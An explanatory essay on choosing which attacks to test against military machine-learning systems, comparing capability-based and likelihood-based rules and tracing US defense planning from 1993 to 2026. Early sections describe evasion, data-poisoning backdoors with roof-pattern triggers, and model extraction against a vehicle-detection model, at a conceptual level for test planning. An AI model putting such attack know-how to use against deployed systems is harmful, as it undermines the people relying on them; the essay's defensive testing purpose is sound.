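# Capabilities-based and threat-based planning as rules for choosing which attacks on military AI to test

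## What has to be chosen when testing military AI against attack?

Force planning means deciding, years ahead, what forces and equipment a military should have. Planners have done this in two main ways. In threat-based planning, they name the enemies, describe one or a few wars against them, and buy what those wars would require. In capabilities-based planning, they assume that nobody can foresee the next war well enough to plan this way, so they prepare for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces them to choose. The US Defense Department officially moved from threat-based to capabilities-based planning in its 2001 defense review, but later backed away from it.

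A military faces a smaller version of the same problem when it tests machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An enemy can trick, corrupt or copy such software in far more ways than any test team can try, so the team has to choose which attacks to test. It can choose based on what an adversary could do or on what the adversary will probably do, and the two approaches can lead to quite different tests.

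### A model that finds vehicles

One example of military AI is a model that finds vehicles in satellite or drone images. It returns boxes around parts of the image, each with a label such as "truck" or "tank" and a confidence score. An analyst looks at the boxes and decides what to do about them.

The example is simplified, but the Pentagon has worked on models of this kind since April 2017, when it set up its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system named after the project. Waltzman and Szayna (2019) complained in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that the 2017 team had no explicit mandate to find ways to detect and counter an enemy's attempts to deceive its models.

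To build the vehicle-finder, people collect a large number of images and mark the vehicles in them. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its boxes match the marks. The developers save the result as a file and install it, and from then on new images go in and boxes come out. That gives an attacker four places to work:

- **The training data.** Anyone who can slip altered pictures or wrong labels into the collection influences what the model learns. This may not take a break-in, since developers often start from public data.
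- **The model file.** A supplier or an intruder can alter it, and a thief can copy it.
- **The input image.** The enemy owns the vehicles in the picture, and can paint them or cover them without going near a computer.
- **The output.** An intruder on the network can delete boxes before the analyst gets them. Someone who can only read the boxes can still learn about the model from them.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing for the US Air Force, gives nearly the same list but adds the surrounding software. The committee thought the most likely risks came through ordinary computer intrusion. It also pointed out that camouflage can do damage at two of the four points, because a disguised vehicle may fool the model and a picture of that vehicle may later end up in the training data.

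### The kinds of attack

An *evasion attack* changes a deployed model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker needs access only to the input. Such an attack makes the vehicle-finder miss a tank or label it as a bus.

In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) demonstrated an attack on a common image-recognition model using a photograph of a building at Georgetown University. The model labelled the original photograph a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the photograph a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. This result does not carry over directly to the vehicle-finder, because Lohn attacked a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. The vehicle-finder is a detector, which also has to locate each object, and detectors generally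 withstand tiny pixel changes better than classifiers, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). Researchers who attack detectors also use printed patches, which people tend to notice, or patterns that cover the entire vehicle.

A *poisoning attack* corrupts the training data or the model itself before deployment. The attacker needs access to the data, the labels, the training code or the supply chain. Poisoning can make the model worse at everything, or it can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a chosen mark appears, such as a pattern on the roof of a truck, and then fails. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

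*Extraction and inversion attacks* steal information. In extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build a close copy. In inversion, the attacker uses the outputs to recover facts about the training data (NIST files this under "data reconstruction"). Both need only the ability to query the model or watch it work, and Lohn reported that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough. Neither attack makes the vehicle-finder miss anything, but an enemy with a copy can later practice evading the model in private, and one who learns what the training pictures contained may learn what the military has been photographing.

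All of this also applies to data other than images. In a December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Shaza Arif gave the examples of evasion attacks on radar and poisoned sonar models that confuse friendly ships with hostile ones.

Testers also have to choose how much the attacker knows about the system, which is separate from what it can touch. NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model, "black-box" if it knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, and "gray-box" if it falls in between. Lohn's castle attack was white-box because he had an exact copy of the model. He compared this to an enemy recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. Keeping the model secret gives the defender only limited protection, because a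 picture doctored to fool one model will often fool others that the attacker has never examined. Without a copy, the attacker can still cause an error, and its main difficulty is causing a particular one.

### Why the team cannot test everything

These choices combine into many possible attacks. An attacker picks a point of attack, works with some level of knowledge, and decides how stealthy to be. Even an attacker who keeps changes too small to notice can limit the number of pixels altered, the change to any one pixel, or the average change across all of them. These details matter because a model that withstands one variant may not withstand similar ones. Lohn describes a defence that works against attackers who limit the average change per pixel but fails against attackers who limit the largest one. The list of attacks also keeps growing, and as of July 2024 NIST had counted more than 11,354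 papers on attacks and defences since 2021.

Suppose the team wants to try ten camouflage patterns on five types of vehicle, from four altitudes and in three kinds of light. That makes 600 cases for one family of evasion attack on one version of the model. The team can run all of them cheaply on a computer with edited pictures, but the results may not predict what happens on a test range. Testing with real paint and an aircraft overhead takes staff, money and range time for each case.

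Almost any mark could be a backdoor's trigger, so testing against all possible triggers is impractical even on a computer, and the National Academies committee called it "intractable". The committee advised making poisoning hard to carry out and building a monitor that checks the deployed model for bad performance. The testers then plant a backdoor of their own to see whether the monitor catches the failure. This is sensible, but the team still has to choose which backdoor to plant.

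Then the developers retrain the model, perhaps because the sensor has changed or the war has moved to different terrain. The team's evasion results now apply to a model no longer in service. The new training data also gives the enemy another chance to poison the model. The committee worried particularly about retraining on images from operations, because the enemy has influenced what those images show. If testing every attack on the list takes a year, the team may never finish the list for any one version of the model.

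### What an enemy can do and what it will do

Intelligence officers faced this problem long before there were AI models to attack. In the 1950s Abbot Smith of the CIA wrote an essay, *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, on how his agency should handle it. He adopted the military's definition of an enemy capability as a course of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect one's own mission. A list of capabilities therefore doesn't predict which of these actions the enemy will take. That prediction concerns the enemy's intentions and rests on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck".

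Strict military teaching held that an intelligence officer must not leave a capability off the list because it seemed improbable. Some went further and said that the commander must prepare for every capability as if its use were certain. Smith found this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it. Any sizeable country can do a vast number of things, so the CIA left out capabilities that were too trivial or too unlikely. Britain could have conquered Iceland, and American interests would have suffered, but no analyst wrote about it because the conquest would have served no British purpose. The CIA still included an unlikely capability if the consequences would be bad enough. Smith thought it highly improbable that the Soviet Union would deliberately run a grave risk of general war with the United States, yet no estimate on the Soviet Union would have left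 that war out.

He was also wary of his own method. Analysts can usually show that a country is physically unable to do something, but rarely that it is politically or psychologically unable, and its objectives may change. He noted that few people would have predicted that the Yugoslav leader Tito would turn against Stalin.

A list of capabilities without probabilities gives a planner almost no help in deciding what to do first. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, describes early Cold War estimates that raised dire possibilities without addressing how likely war was. One, from December 1950, said that nobody could disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war. CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith's essay, said the intelligence officer's job was to give the enemy's capabilities and also their relative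 probability, where the available information provides a basis for it. Much of the dispute over attacks on machine learning is about how often the available information provides that basis.

### The two rules

Under the **capability rule**, a team tests the most damaging attacks within the adversary's reach, regardless of how likely it thinks they are. Under the **likelihood rule**, it estimates how likely each attack is, multiplies that by how bad the consequences would be (there are several formulas for this), and tests the attacks with the highest scores. The capability rule borrows from capabilities-based planning, and the likelihood rule borrows from threat-based planning, which focuses on particular enemies and what they are expected to do.

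Suppose the team has time to test the vehicle-finder against one more attack and must choose between two. One is a backdoor in the training data that would hide every vehicle carrying a certain roof pattern, on the day the enemy chooses. The other is cheap netting that makes the model miss some vehicles some of the time. A team following the capability rule tests the backdoor if the enemy could plausibly gain access to the training data. A team following the likelihood rule probably tests the netting, because it expects to encounter netting every week. It would test the backdoor instead only if it judged the potential damage large enough to outweigh the low probability of the attack.

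To apply the capability rule, the team needs to know what the adversary can access, what it knows, how skilled and well funded it is, and how much damage each attack would do. The likelihood rule requires all of this plus some idea of what the adversary wants, what it has done before and what it would find easier to do instead. Even the capability rule takes judgement, because whether an attack is within reach is not a yes-or-no fact. Smith separated gross capability, what an enemy could do if unopposed, from net capability, what it could do against opposition. Fooling the model alone in a laboratory shows only gross capability, while getting a column of tanks past the model, the analyst and any other sensors takes net capability. An attack can therefore look very damaging when judged by gross capability but achieve little against opposition.

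The two rules are also likely to lead to different mistakes. A team using the capability rule can spend its budget on attacks that nobody will mount. A rich and skilled state could carry out almost any attack, so the rule removes few candidates, and the most spectacular ones go to the top of the list. In the example, the team never tests the netting, and the model misses trucks throughout the war. A team using the likelihood rule can neglect a rare disaster. It may put the backdoor's probability close to zero because nobody has caught an enemy planting one, even though a successful backdoor would have gone undetected.

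## How did the Pentagon's planning model change after 2001?

The Defense Department moved to capabilities-based planning in 2001 and drifted back to planning against named countries over the next two decades. Both shifts seem to have changed the forces less than the announcements suggested. If planners did not begin testing the force against different wars or buying different things, they mostly changed the name of their method.

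### From the Soviet Union to two regional wars

For 40 years after Robert McNamara took over the Pentagon in 1961, planners mostly worked from a bounding threat, an adversary so demanding that they assumed forces able to meet it could also meet lesser ones. According to *Threats or Capabilities?*, a 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bounding threat was first the Soviet Union and later a set of regional powers. Planners paired it with a point scenario, a single war whose enemy, place and other main assumptions they fixed in advance. That let them calculate how many divisions and aircraft they needed. But the editorial notes that the Air Force planned its transport fleet around general capacity, and that nuclear planners had avoided specific scenarios since the 1960s.

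The editors complained that planners who concentrated on particular wars missed others. When the Senate questioned Dick Cheney in March 1989, before he became defense secretary, nobody mentioned Iraq in the discussion of threat scenarios. Seventeen months later, Iraq invaded Kuwait. Cheney fought that war with weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, which came from programs Harold Brown had started as defense secretary in the late 1970s. The editors treat this as evidence for buying broadly useful capabilities. It could equally support planning against the bounding threat, because Brown was preparing to fight the Soviet Union and his weapons also worked against Iraq.

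When the Soviet Union collapsed, planners needed another standard. In the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, President Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, chose the ability to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001* (Schrader, Lewis and Brown, 2003), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, places the wars "nominally" in Southwest Asia and Northeast Asia, which in practice meant Iraq and North Korea. Aspin's staff considered a cheaper option, "win-hold-win", in which US forces would win one war while holding the other enemy in place, and a more expensive one, "win-win". Even then, they acknowledged that the planned forces would fall short without improvements such as more transport ships and aircraft.

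This was still threat-based planning, with smaller enemies. It also kept the bounding assumption, since the 1993 review treated peacekeeping and interventions as work that the forces for the two wars could largely handle. By 1997 the military services and the Joint Staff were reporting that such work caused serious problems. Unlike a short war, a peacekeeping mission that lasts for years needs fresh units to replace the ones that go home. The same mistake is possible in machine learning, where a defence that survives one hard test may still fail an easier test of another kind. Lohn's defence, for example, held against one kind of pixel change and failed against another.

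In 1997, the first Quadrennial Defense Review, a review of strategy and forces ordered by Congress, kept the two-war standard. Critics suspected that the standard had little to do with threats. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, quotes an outside panel of that year, which worried that the standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure". If the panel was right, planners were starting from the forces they had and choosing wars to match. RAND's interviews with the services' staffs give the suspicion some support, because the staffs had gone into the review mainly to limit the damage to their budgets. The review ended with orders to cut 15,000 to 25,000 personnel, and the services carried out only part of the cuts.

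### What the 2001 review changed and what it kept

Donald Rumsfeld became defense secretary in January 2001 and wanted to drop the two-war standard. On 20 June, Garamone (2001) reported in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* that a senior defense official had dismissed the 1990s approach as "scenario-based, threat-based planning". The official thought lists of likely enemies didn't matter, since planners could forecast the dangers without them. He mentioned terrorism, ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and attempts to keep US forces out of a region. He also expected the military to stay about the same size.

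The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) came out on 30 September, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. In his foreword, Rumsfeld wrote that a central objective of the review had been to move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model. The new model would focus "more on how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary was or where the war took place. The department reasoned that it could not know with confidence which country, group of countries or non-state organisation would threaten the United States decades later, but that it could anticipate the capabilities such an adversary might use.

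Rumsfeld said that his staff had largely finished the review before the attacks. Garamone's article can't confirm that, since the official was giving only initial feelings in June, but it shows that the preference for the new approach came before the attacks. Rumsfeld also said that the attacks confirmed the review's direction, which is harder to believe. The review's emphasis on surprise and homeland defense fits 11 September, but it would have fitted many other disasters too.

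The department's own report gives a reason to doubt how well anyone can know how an enemy will fight without knowing who the enemy is. Its leaders admitted that the speed of other states' missile and weapons programs had surprised them, and they thought it unlikely that they could predict the speed of future ones. So the department claimed to know which kinds of weapon an enemy might use, but had much less idea when any enemy would have them. That matters if the budget is fixed, because money spent ten years too early on one defence isn't available for another. A test team has a similar problem if it knows that backdoors are possible but not whether its enemy can plant one yet.

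Part of the report did change the planning method. The department told planners to stop optimizing for wars in Northeast and Southwest Asia, to build a "portfolio of capabilities" useful in many places, and to consider scenarios other than an army crossing a border. Planners now explicitly included homeland defense, forces stationed abroad and smaller operations when sizing the force, which addressed a weakness of the 1993 standard.

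The department also kept much of its earlier approach. For planning purposes, US forces still had to defeat attacks "in any two theaters of operation in overlapping timeframes". In one of the two, they had to be able to win decisively, if necessary by occupying the country and replacing its government. The standard no longer specified where the two theaters would be, but in the same report the department promised to go on meeting its commitments in Southwest and Northeast Asia, the two regions it had planned around in 1993. It also warned that "a military competitor with a formidable resource base" might emerge in Asia, a description that fits China, though the warning did not name it.

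The department kept its existing forces for the time being. It used its ten active Army divisions, 12 aircraft carriers and 46 active fighter squadrons as a baseline and tested them against several combinations of scenarios. It judged the risk moderate overall and high in some combinations. Using scenarios was consistent with the new approach, because capabilities-based planning, as the RAND analyst Paul Davis describes it, also uses them, but in much greater variety. Judging by the report, planners in 2001 had begun to consider a wider set of wars but had not yet changed what they bought.

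### Capabilities as paperwork

In 2003 the Pentagon built capabilities-based planning into how it decides which equipment to develop, through a new procedure called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Until then each service had largely set its own requirements. Under JCIDS, according to the reference site AcqNotes, a program's sponsor had to identify a capability that the forces needed and state the performance that would provide it, then document both and get them through a joint review.

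An office that wanted a new reconnaissance drone, for example, had to describe and quantify the need, such as finding vehicles at night from a certain distance, rather than simply ask for a drone. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists of the services' vice chiefs under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the final approval, called validation. Under a later version of the rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3170.01H* (2012), review boards grouped similar capabilities to compare them. One stated purpose was "capabilities-based force development".

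The meaning of "capability" shifted between the 2001 review and JCIDS. Under the review, planners were supposed to start with what an enemy might be able to do and work out from that what US forces would need. JCIDS dealt mostly with what US forces should be able to do, and a sponsor could write a good requirement of that kind from a single favorite scenario. JCIDS therefore changed the procedure a great deal and spread the vocabulary of capabilities-based planning through the whole department, but it did not ensure that anyone considered a wide range of enemies.

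The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) became widely unpopular. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* cites a February 2025 paper by two defense analysts, William Greenwalt and Dan Patt, which found that a requirement could spend upwards of 800 days in the system, or more than two years and two budget cycles. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the vice chiefs had come to support one another's requirements in return for support for their own. One of the two analysts argued in Breaking Defense (2025) that the worst fault was the separation of needs from money, since the Joint Requirements Oversight Council could validate a requirement without anyone having to pay for it.

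Greenwalt and Patt were recommending their own replacement for JCIDS, and 800 days was an upper figure, not an average. But officers who had run the system also wanted it abolished or rebuilt. Admiral Christopher Grady, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it had been "in significant need of reform". The complaints were about slow approvals, traded favors and missing budgets, not about preparing for many possible enemies instead of a few named ones. Those problems would have harmed a threat-based system just as much. The failure of JCIDS is therefore weak evidence against capabilities-based planning, even though the two shared the word "capabilities" for 22 years.

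### Back to named enemies

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did more damage to the idea of capabilities-based planning. Supporters of the ground forces complained that Rumsfeld's Pentagon was buying advanced equipment for wars far in the future, especially the F-22 fighter, and shortchanging the soldiers fighting insurgents. The columnist and retired Army officer Ralph Peters compared this to buying flood insurance while the house is on fire. James Mattis, then a Marine general, worried that the public might not support a defense budget if nobody could say what the threat was.

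Peters's complaint is about whether to plan for present or future threats. Capabilities-based planning allows for preparing against insurgents, since they are among the enemies a country might face, so a planner who left them out had applied the method badly. Mattis's point is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the method picked the right forces.

Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, sided with the critics. On 16 July 2009 he told the Economic Club of Chicago that defense spending must not lose touch with "the very real threats of today", according to Quigley's *Defense Department must end business as usual, Gates says*. Inside Defense reported that he was defending limits on the F-22 and missile defense. He also mentioned tomorrow's growing threats in the same sentence, so he wasn't proposing to plan only for the wars then under way.

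The 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a sharper version, in which Gates wanted to plan for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". Its editors reported that officials preparing the next defense review were relying heavily on scenarios about specific countries. Gates also planned to add some 20,000 soldiers to the Army, while the Air Force stopped expanding its fighter fleet and turned toward drones and propeller aircraft. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so its editors had a stake in the F-22. But both the scenarios and the purchases had changed, which makes 2009 a clearer change of method than 2001.

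The editors thought threat-based planning was dangerous, and they listed surprises that they blamed on its narrowness: the Gulf War, Kosovo, 11 September, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The last two came after Rumsfeld's switch to capabilities-based planning, so they count against that approach as well, at least as the Pentagon practiced it. The editors recommended a mixture of the two.

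The whole shift looks smaller when judged by the standards the department has used to size its forces. The table follows Hoffman's summary, except for the last row, which comes from *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Year | What US forces had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time |
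| 1997 | Defeat large-scale aggression in two theaters |
| 2001 | Swiftly defeat two attackers, one of them decisively |
| 2006 | Win two conventional wars, or one conventional and one irregular |
| 2010 | Win two large land campaigns, or one large air and naval campaign with a second conflict elsewhere |
| 2014 | Defeat one regional enemy, and frustrate or punish a second |
| 2018 | Defeat one great power, and deter an opportunistic attack in a second theater |
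| 2022 | Much the same as in 2018 |
| 2026 | Fight one major war, with allies responsible for the second |

Every row includes two conflicts, whatever the department called its planning method at the time. Gates's 2010 review offered alternatives, so it hardly returned to a single point scenario. The biggest change over the three decades is in what US forces are expected to do about the second enemy. At first they had to defeat it, then only to frustrate it, then to deter it, and now they largely leave it to allies. Tighter budgets and the growth of China explain that change better than any new theory of planning does.

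Naming enemies also led to failures. In the 2014 review, the Obama administration treated Russia and China as both threats and possible partners, and thought that al Qaeda's threat in Iraq had diminished. CSIS notes that Russia's occupation of Crimea and the rise of ISIS soon overturned those judgements.

The first Trump administration's 2018 National Defense Strategy put China and Russia at the center and said that competition between states, "not terrorism", was the main concern. In peacetime, US forces would deter aggression in three regions. In an all-out war, they would defeat one great power and try to deter anyone else from taking advantage. For the first time since the collapse of the Soviet Union, the bounding threat was a great power instead of a pair of regional enemies.

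In 2018 the department clearly changed the enemy it measured itself against, but its purchases don't show that it fully abandoned capabilities-based planning. Hoffman reports that between 2018 and 2022 the department's leaders knowingly accepted the risk of a second war so that they could pay for modernization instead of more units. They put the money into research on command and control, space and autonomous systems. Much of that research would be useful against almost any advanced enemy, and Rumsfeld could have defended it in 2001 on the same grounds.

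In its 2022 strategy, the Biden administration called China the "pacing challenge", the rival whose progress sets the pace for US forces, and ranked it above the "acute threat" of Russia. Hoffman considers this the same logic as in 2018, but with far more sophisticated scenario testing. That may mean planners kept the same main enemy while varying the kind of war they planned for, which would be a capabilities-based technique within a threat-based strategy.

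The second Trump administration went further in classified interim guidance issued in March 2025. According to CSIS, the guidance reportedly made China the "sole pacing threat" and a Chinese seizure of Taiwan the "sole pacing scenario", which the department was to prevent while also defending the United States itself. If the reported wording is right, this is the closest the department has come to a point scenario since the Cold War.

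### The end of JCIDS and the strategy of 2026

On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close JCIDS within 120 days. The details are in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memorandum dated 7 November. (The administration now calls the department the Department of War, although the legal name has not changed.)

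Each service now decides its own requirements again. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council no longer validates them, except where the law requires it. Each year it ranks "Key Operational Problems" for the forces as a whole, which it derives from the National Defense Strategy and the military's concept of how it would fight. A new board takes problems from the top of the list and recommends funding to solve them from a reserve that the department sets aside in each budget, starting with fiscal year 2027. A second new body works with companies on possible solutions and organizes experiments to test them.

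The replacement formally took effect in January 2026 (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). The official slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, contrast it with JCIDS, under which reviewers could reject a document for its formatting. According to the slides, the new process aims to resolve the hardest problems with funded equipment "within a single budget cycle". For urgent needs in an ongoing conflict, it allows 15 days for approval and a year to get a first version into use.

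This is a large change in procedure, and the link to money answers the critics' main complaint. It doesn't settle whether planners should name their enemies. The slides call the new process "threat-informed", but their definition of an operational problem, something that keeps the forces from an objective "based on doctrine, threat, or concept", covers nearly everything. The council could rank a threat-based problem, such as "Chinese missiles prevent ships from approaching Taiwan", or a capabilities-based one, such as "ships cannot operate within range of large numbers of accurate missiles". Because the council takes its problems from the strategy, the list will probably be about as threat-based as the strategy is.

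Capabilities-based planning was supposed to force choices within a budget. JCIDS was also meant to set priorities, but its approvals came without money. A ranked list with funds attached might force those choices better than JCIDS, the system named for capabilities. A lot depends on who does the ranking. Gunzinger considers the new arrangement an improvement, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that leaving out the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy, was "a huge mistake".

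The new strategy followed on 23 January 2026. It ranks defending the homeland first and deterring China second, and gives European allies the main responsibility for Russia. On terrorism, it concentrates on groups with both the "capability and intent" to strike the United States. This is a stricter standard than Rumsfeld's, which was based only on capability. CSIS points out that the administration has nevertheless attacked the Houthis in Yemen and extremists in Nigeria, neither of whom threatened the United States directly.

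It is hard to judge whether any of this changed the method. The published strategy gives no figures for the size or structure of the forces, so outsiders can't see what forces the new priorities would lead to. The ranking of threats may also be less firm than it looks. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) cites a Stimson Center expert who objects that the administration ranks the threats and then implies that it can deal with high and low priorities at the same time.

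### Planning by mission

Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine and Pentagon official, had proposed a different approach in June 2025, while the administration was still working on its strategy. He objected that a two-war standard encourages the department to keep more units than it can afford. It might end up with about 70 percent of the people and 70 percent of the modern equipment that two wars would need, and be underprepared for both. He wanted planners to start with a ranked list of missions and assign forces and money to each:

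1. Defend the homeland.
2. Deter aggression in Asia, with allies.
3. Provide a modern nuclear deterrent.
4. Conduct unconventional warfare, including counterterrorism and help for foreign forces.
5. Deter aggression in Europe, with allies.
6. Improve security in space.

Hoffman's list resembles the 2001 review more than its new name suggests. Rumsfeld's planners had also sized the force for several tasks at once, from homeland defense to small operations abroad. Hoffman adds a strict order, which makes it harder to pretend that the budget covers everything. His list also shows costs that a standard about winning two conventional wars leaves out, such as nuclear modernization, which competes with ships and aircraft for money.

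Hoffman also plans against named enemies. Two of his missions are tied to regions, and he would check the force against a long war in the Indo-Pacific and a NATO war with Russia. The second scenario is a hedge, because a force designed only for Taiwan would consist largely of ships, aircraft and missiles, and might lack the armor for a land war elsewhere. Like Rumsfeld, he cites America's poor record of predicting its wars as a reason to build in some adaptability.

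His ranking also depends on the questions of the likelihood rule: how probable it is that a second enemy would attack while the United States was busy with the first, and how much damage that would do. He thinks such attacks have been rare. The Soviet Union didn't move against Western Europe during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and by his account neither Moscow nor Beijing exploited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan until Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

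This leaves out Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, when much of the US Army was committed in Iraq. The Cold War cases are also ambiguous, because the United States kept large forces in Europe throughout, and those forces may be why nothing happened. A planner who reads the record that way would rank Europe higher than fifth.

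## How does capabilities-based planning work, and does it ignore likelihood?

Capabilities-based planning does consider likelihood, although critics and supporters sometimes talk as if it doesn't. Planners judge roughly which wars are plausible and which matter most, but they don't decide what to buy by multiplying each war's probability by its consequences.

The standard account is Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Published by RAND a few months after the 2001 defense review, it was written to show the defense secretary's staff how to carry out what the review had announced. Davis's version of capabilities-based planning has four steps: list the worries, expand each into a space of possible scenarios, assess the options across that space, and choose among them within a budget.

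### From a list of worries to a scenario space

Planners begin by listing the wars and crises that could plausibly involve their forces. Davis lists 15 for forces that fight overseas, including an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states and a campaign against drug lords in Latin America. Some entries name no country, such as an intervention in the "next Kosovo". He calls these "name-level" scenarios, because they give little more than the name of a war. Planners don't rank the list, because it is only meant to make them consider a wider range of situations.

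Planners then look for difficult operations that the listed wars have in common. Davis picked seven, including halting an invading army quickly and destroying mobile missile launchers. He left out those the services would take care of anyway. For example, he thought the defense secretary would be wasting time by urging the Air Force to make sure it could win control of the air.

In the second step, planners open each name-level scenario into a scenario space, the whole set of cases they get by varying its uncertain assumptions. Davis sorts the assumptions into six categories:

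1. The political and military context, such as how the war starts, who is allied with whom and how much warning there is.
2. Each side's objectives and strategies. An enemy might, for example, threaten neighboring states that let US forces use their bases.
3. The size and type of the forces.
4. How effective those forces are, given their training, morale and cohesion.
5. The environment, including terrain and weather.
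6. Other assumptions in the planners' model, such as how fast units move and how well weapons work in real combat.

He adds that the definition of success could count as a seventh, since halting an invasion early is much harder than halting it eventually.

A point scenario fixes a single value for each of these. Davis disagrees with its defenders, who often assume that this is safe if the values are grim enough. He argues that a scenario that is hard in one way is usually easy in another. An enemy that assembles a huge army gives warning while it does so, and a smaller army that attacks by surprise may be harder to stop. He found it ironic that people accused the Pentagon of planning for the worst case, because its standard scenarios were very optimistic about some things.

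### Halting an army within 100 km

In the third step, planners work out how well each option for forces and equipment would do across the scenario space. The result is a map of the conditions in which the option succeeds, fails or could go either way, rather than a single score. Because a real problem can involve thousands or even millions of cases, analysts start with a simple model with perhaps a dozen variables, which they change together instead of one at a time. They use detailed simulations and war games to check that the simple model makes sense.

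Davis's main example is an invasion that US forces have to stop with aircraft and missiles alone, before the attacker has advanced 100 km. That is roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army facing little resistance on the ground can cover 40 to 100 km a day, so the defender has between one day and two and a half. The outcome depends on five variables:

- the attacker's average speed;
- the number of armored vehicles the defender must destroy before the attack stops;
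- the time lost at the start, while enemy air defences keep the defender from attacking;
- the number of vehicles each "shooter" destroys per day, where a shooter is an F-16 or its equivalent in bombers, naval aircraft or missiles;
- the number of shooters available on the first day of the war.

According to Davis, the defender can meet the goal if it suppresses or evades the air defences within a day, holds the enemy's speed to 35 km a day, needs to destroy only 1,000 vehicles, destroys at least four per shooter per day, and has at least 100 shooters on the first day.

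A simplified calculation shows why it takes all five. The distance the army covers is roughly

speed × (initial delay + vehicles to destroy ÷ vehicles destroyed per day).

If 100 shooters each destroy four vehicles a day, they destroy 400 a day and need two and a half days after the first day's delay. By then the army has advanced about 122 km. Davis's charts assume that 12 more shooters arrive each day, which reduces the distance to about 105 km, close to the goal. The table keeps those reinforcements and changes one to three variables at a time. Its figures come from the simplified formula, not Davis's own model, but they show the same pattern as the model's.

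| Conditions | Approximate halt distance |
|---|---|
| The combination above | 105 km |
| The enemy moves at 70 km a day | 210 km |
| The defender must destroy 3,000 vehicles | 220 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 225 km |
| 200 shooters, eight vehicles each per day | 55 km |
| 200 shooters, eight vehicles each, enemy at 70 km a day | 110 km |

If the air defences hold out for five days, the army covers 175 km before anyone attacks it, and extra aircraft can't change that. Davis compared the cases and saw reasons to keep forces near the likely battlefield, to have a joint headquarters already running when war begins, and to buy weapons that aircraft can launch from beyond the reach of air defences. A planner who looked only at the favorable case might buy more aircraft instead.

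The example also depends more on the enemy than its general form suggests. A thousand vehicles could be a fifth of a five-division army whose soldiers don't much want to fight, or half of a two-division army whose soldiers do. Planners can't choose between those cases without knowing something about the soldiers. The underlying study was set in the deserts of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Davis notes that the variables would change somewhat for Korea.

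### Choosing within a budget

In the fourth step, planners compare options that serve different purposes and decide what to pay for. Davis suggests a scorecard on which officials rate each option from 0 to 10 for how much it would help in two classes of war, in managing the force, and in reassuring allies and deterring enemies. They weight the scores, add them up and compare the total with the option's cost. In his invented figures, a package of small guided bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million, so the bombs come first.

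Davis says there is no objective way to set the weights, so he recommends filling in the scorecard several times, from the viewpoints of officials who disagree. One official might care most about being ready for a war now, and another about modernizing for a later war against a great power. If an option ranks near the top each time, the officials can fund it without settling their argument. He also thinks they can often skip the scorecard, because some cheap, useful options are obvious once somebody looks for them.

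In this step, planners also decide how much of each capability to buy. The United States, for example, keeps enough parachute forces to drop a brigade, but not a division. Davis explains that planners had trouble thinking of circumstances in which a bigger drop would be a good idea, and that a bigger force would be expensive.

### Where likelihood comes in

Likelihood enters this process at two points, without numerical probabilities. First, planners list only "plausible" wars, leaving out those they consider too far-fetched. Later, when officials give one class of war twice the weight of another, as Davis does in his example, they may do so partly because they think it more likely. In *Rethinking Defense Planning* (2007), a paper on what Congress could do to improve the process, Davis says explicitly that some possibilities are far more likely than others, but he considers the details impossible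 to predict.

He is doubtful about assigning a probability to the war itself, but he doesn't object to using probabilities once the conditions of a battle are given. At that point, he wants planners to make success as probable as they can. He mentions the army rule of thumb that an attacker with three times the defender's strength has about an even chance against prepared positions, and needs about six times to be confident of winning with few losses.

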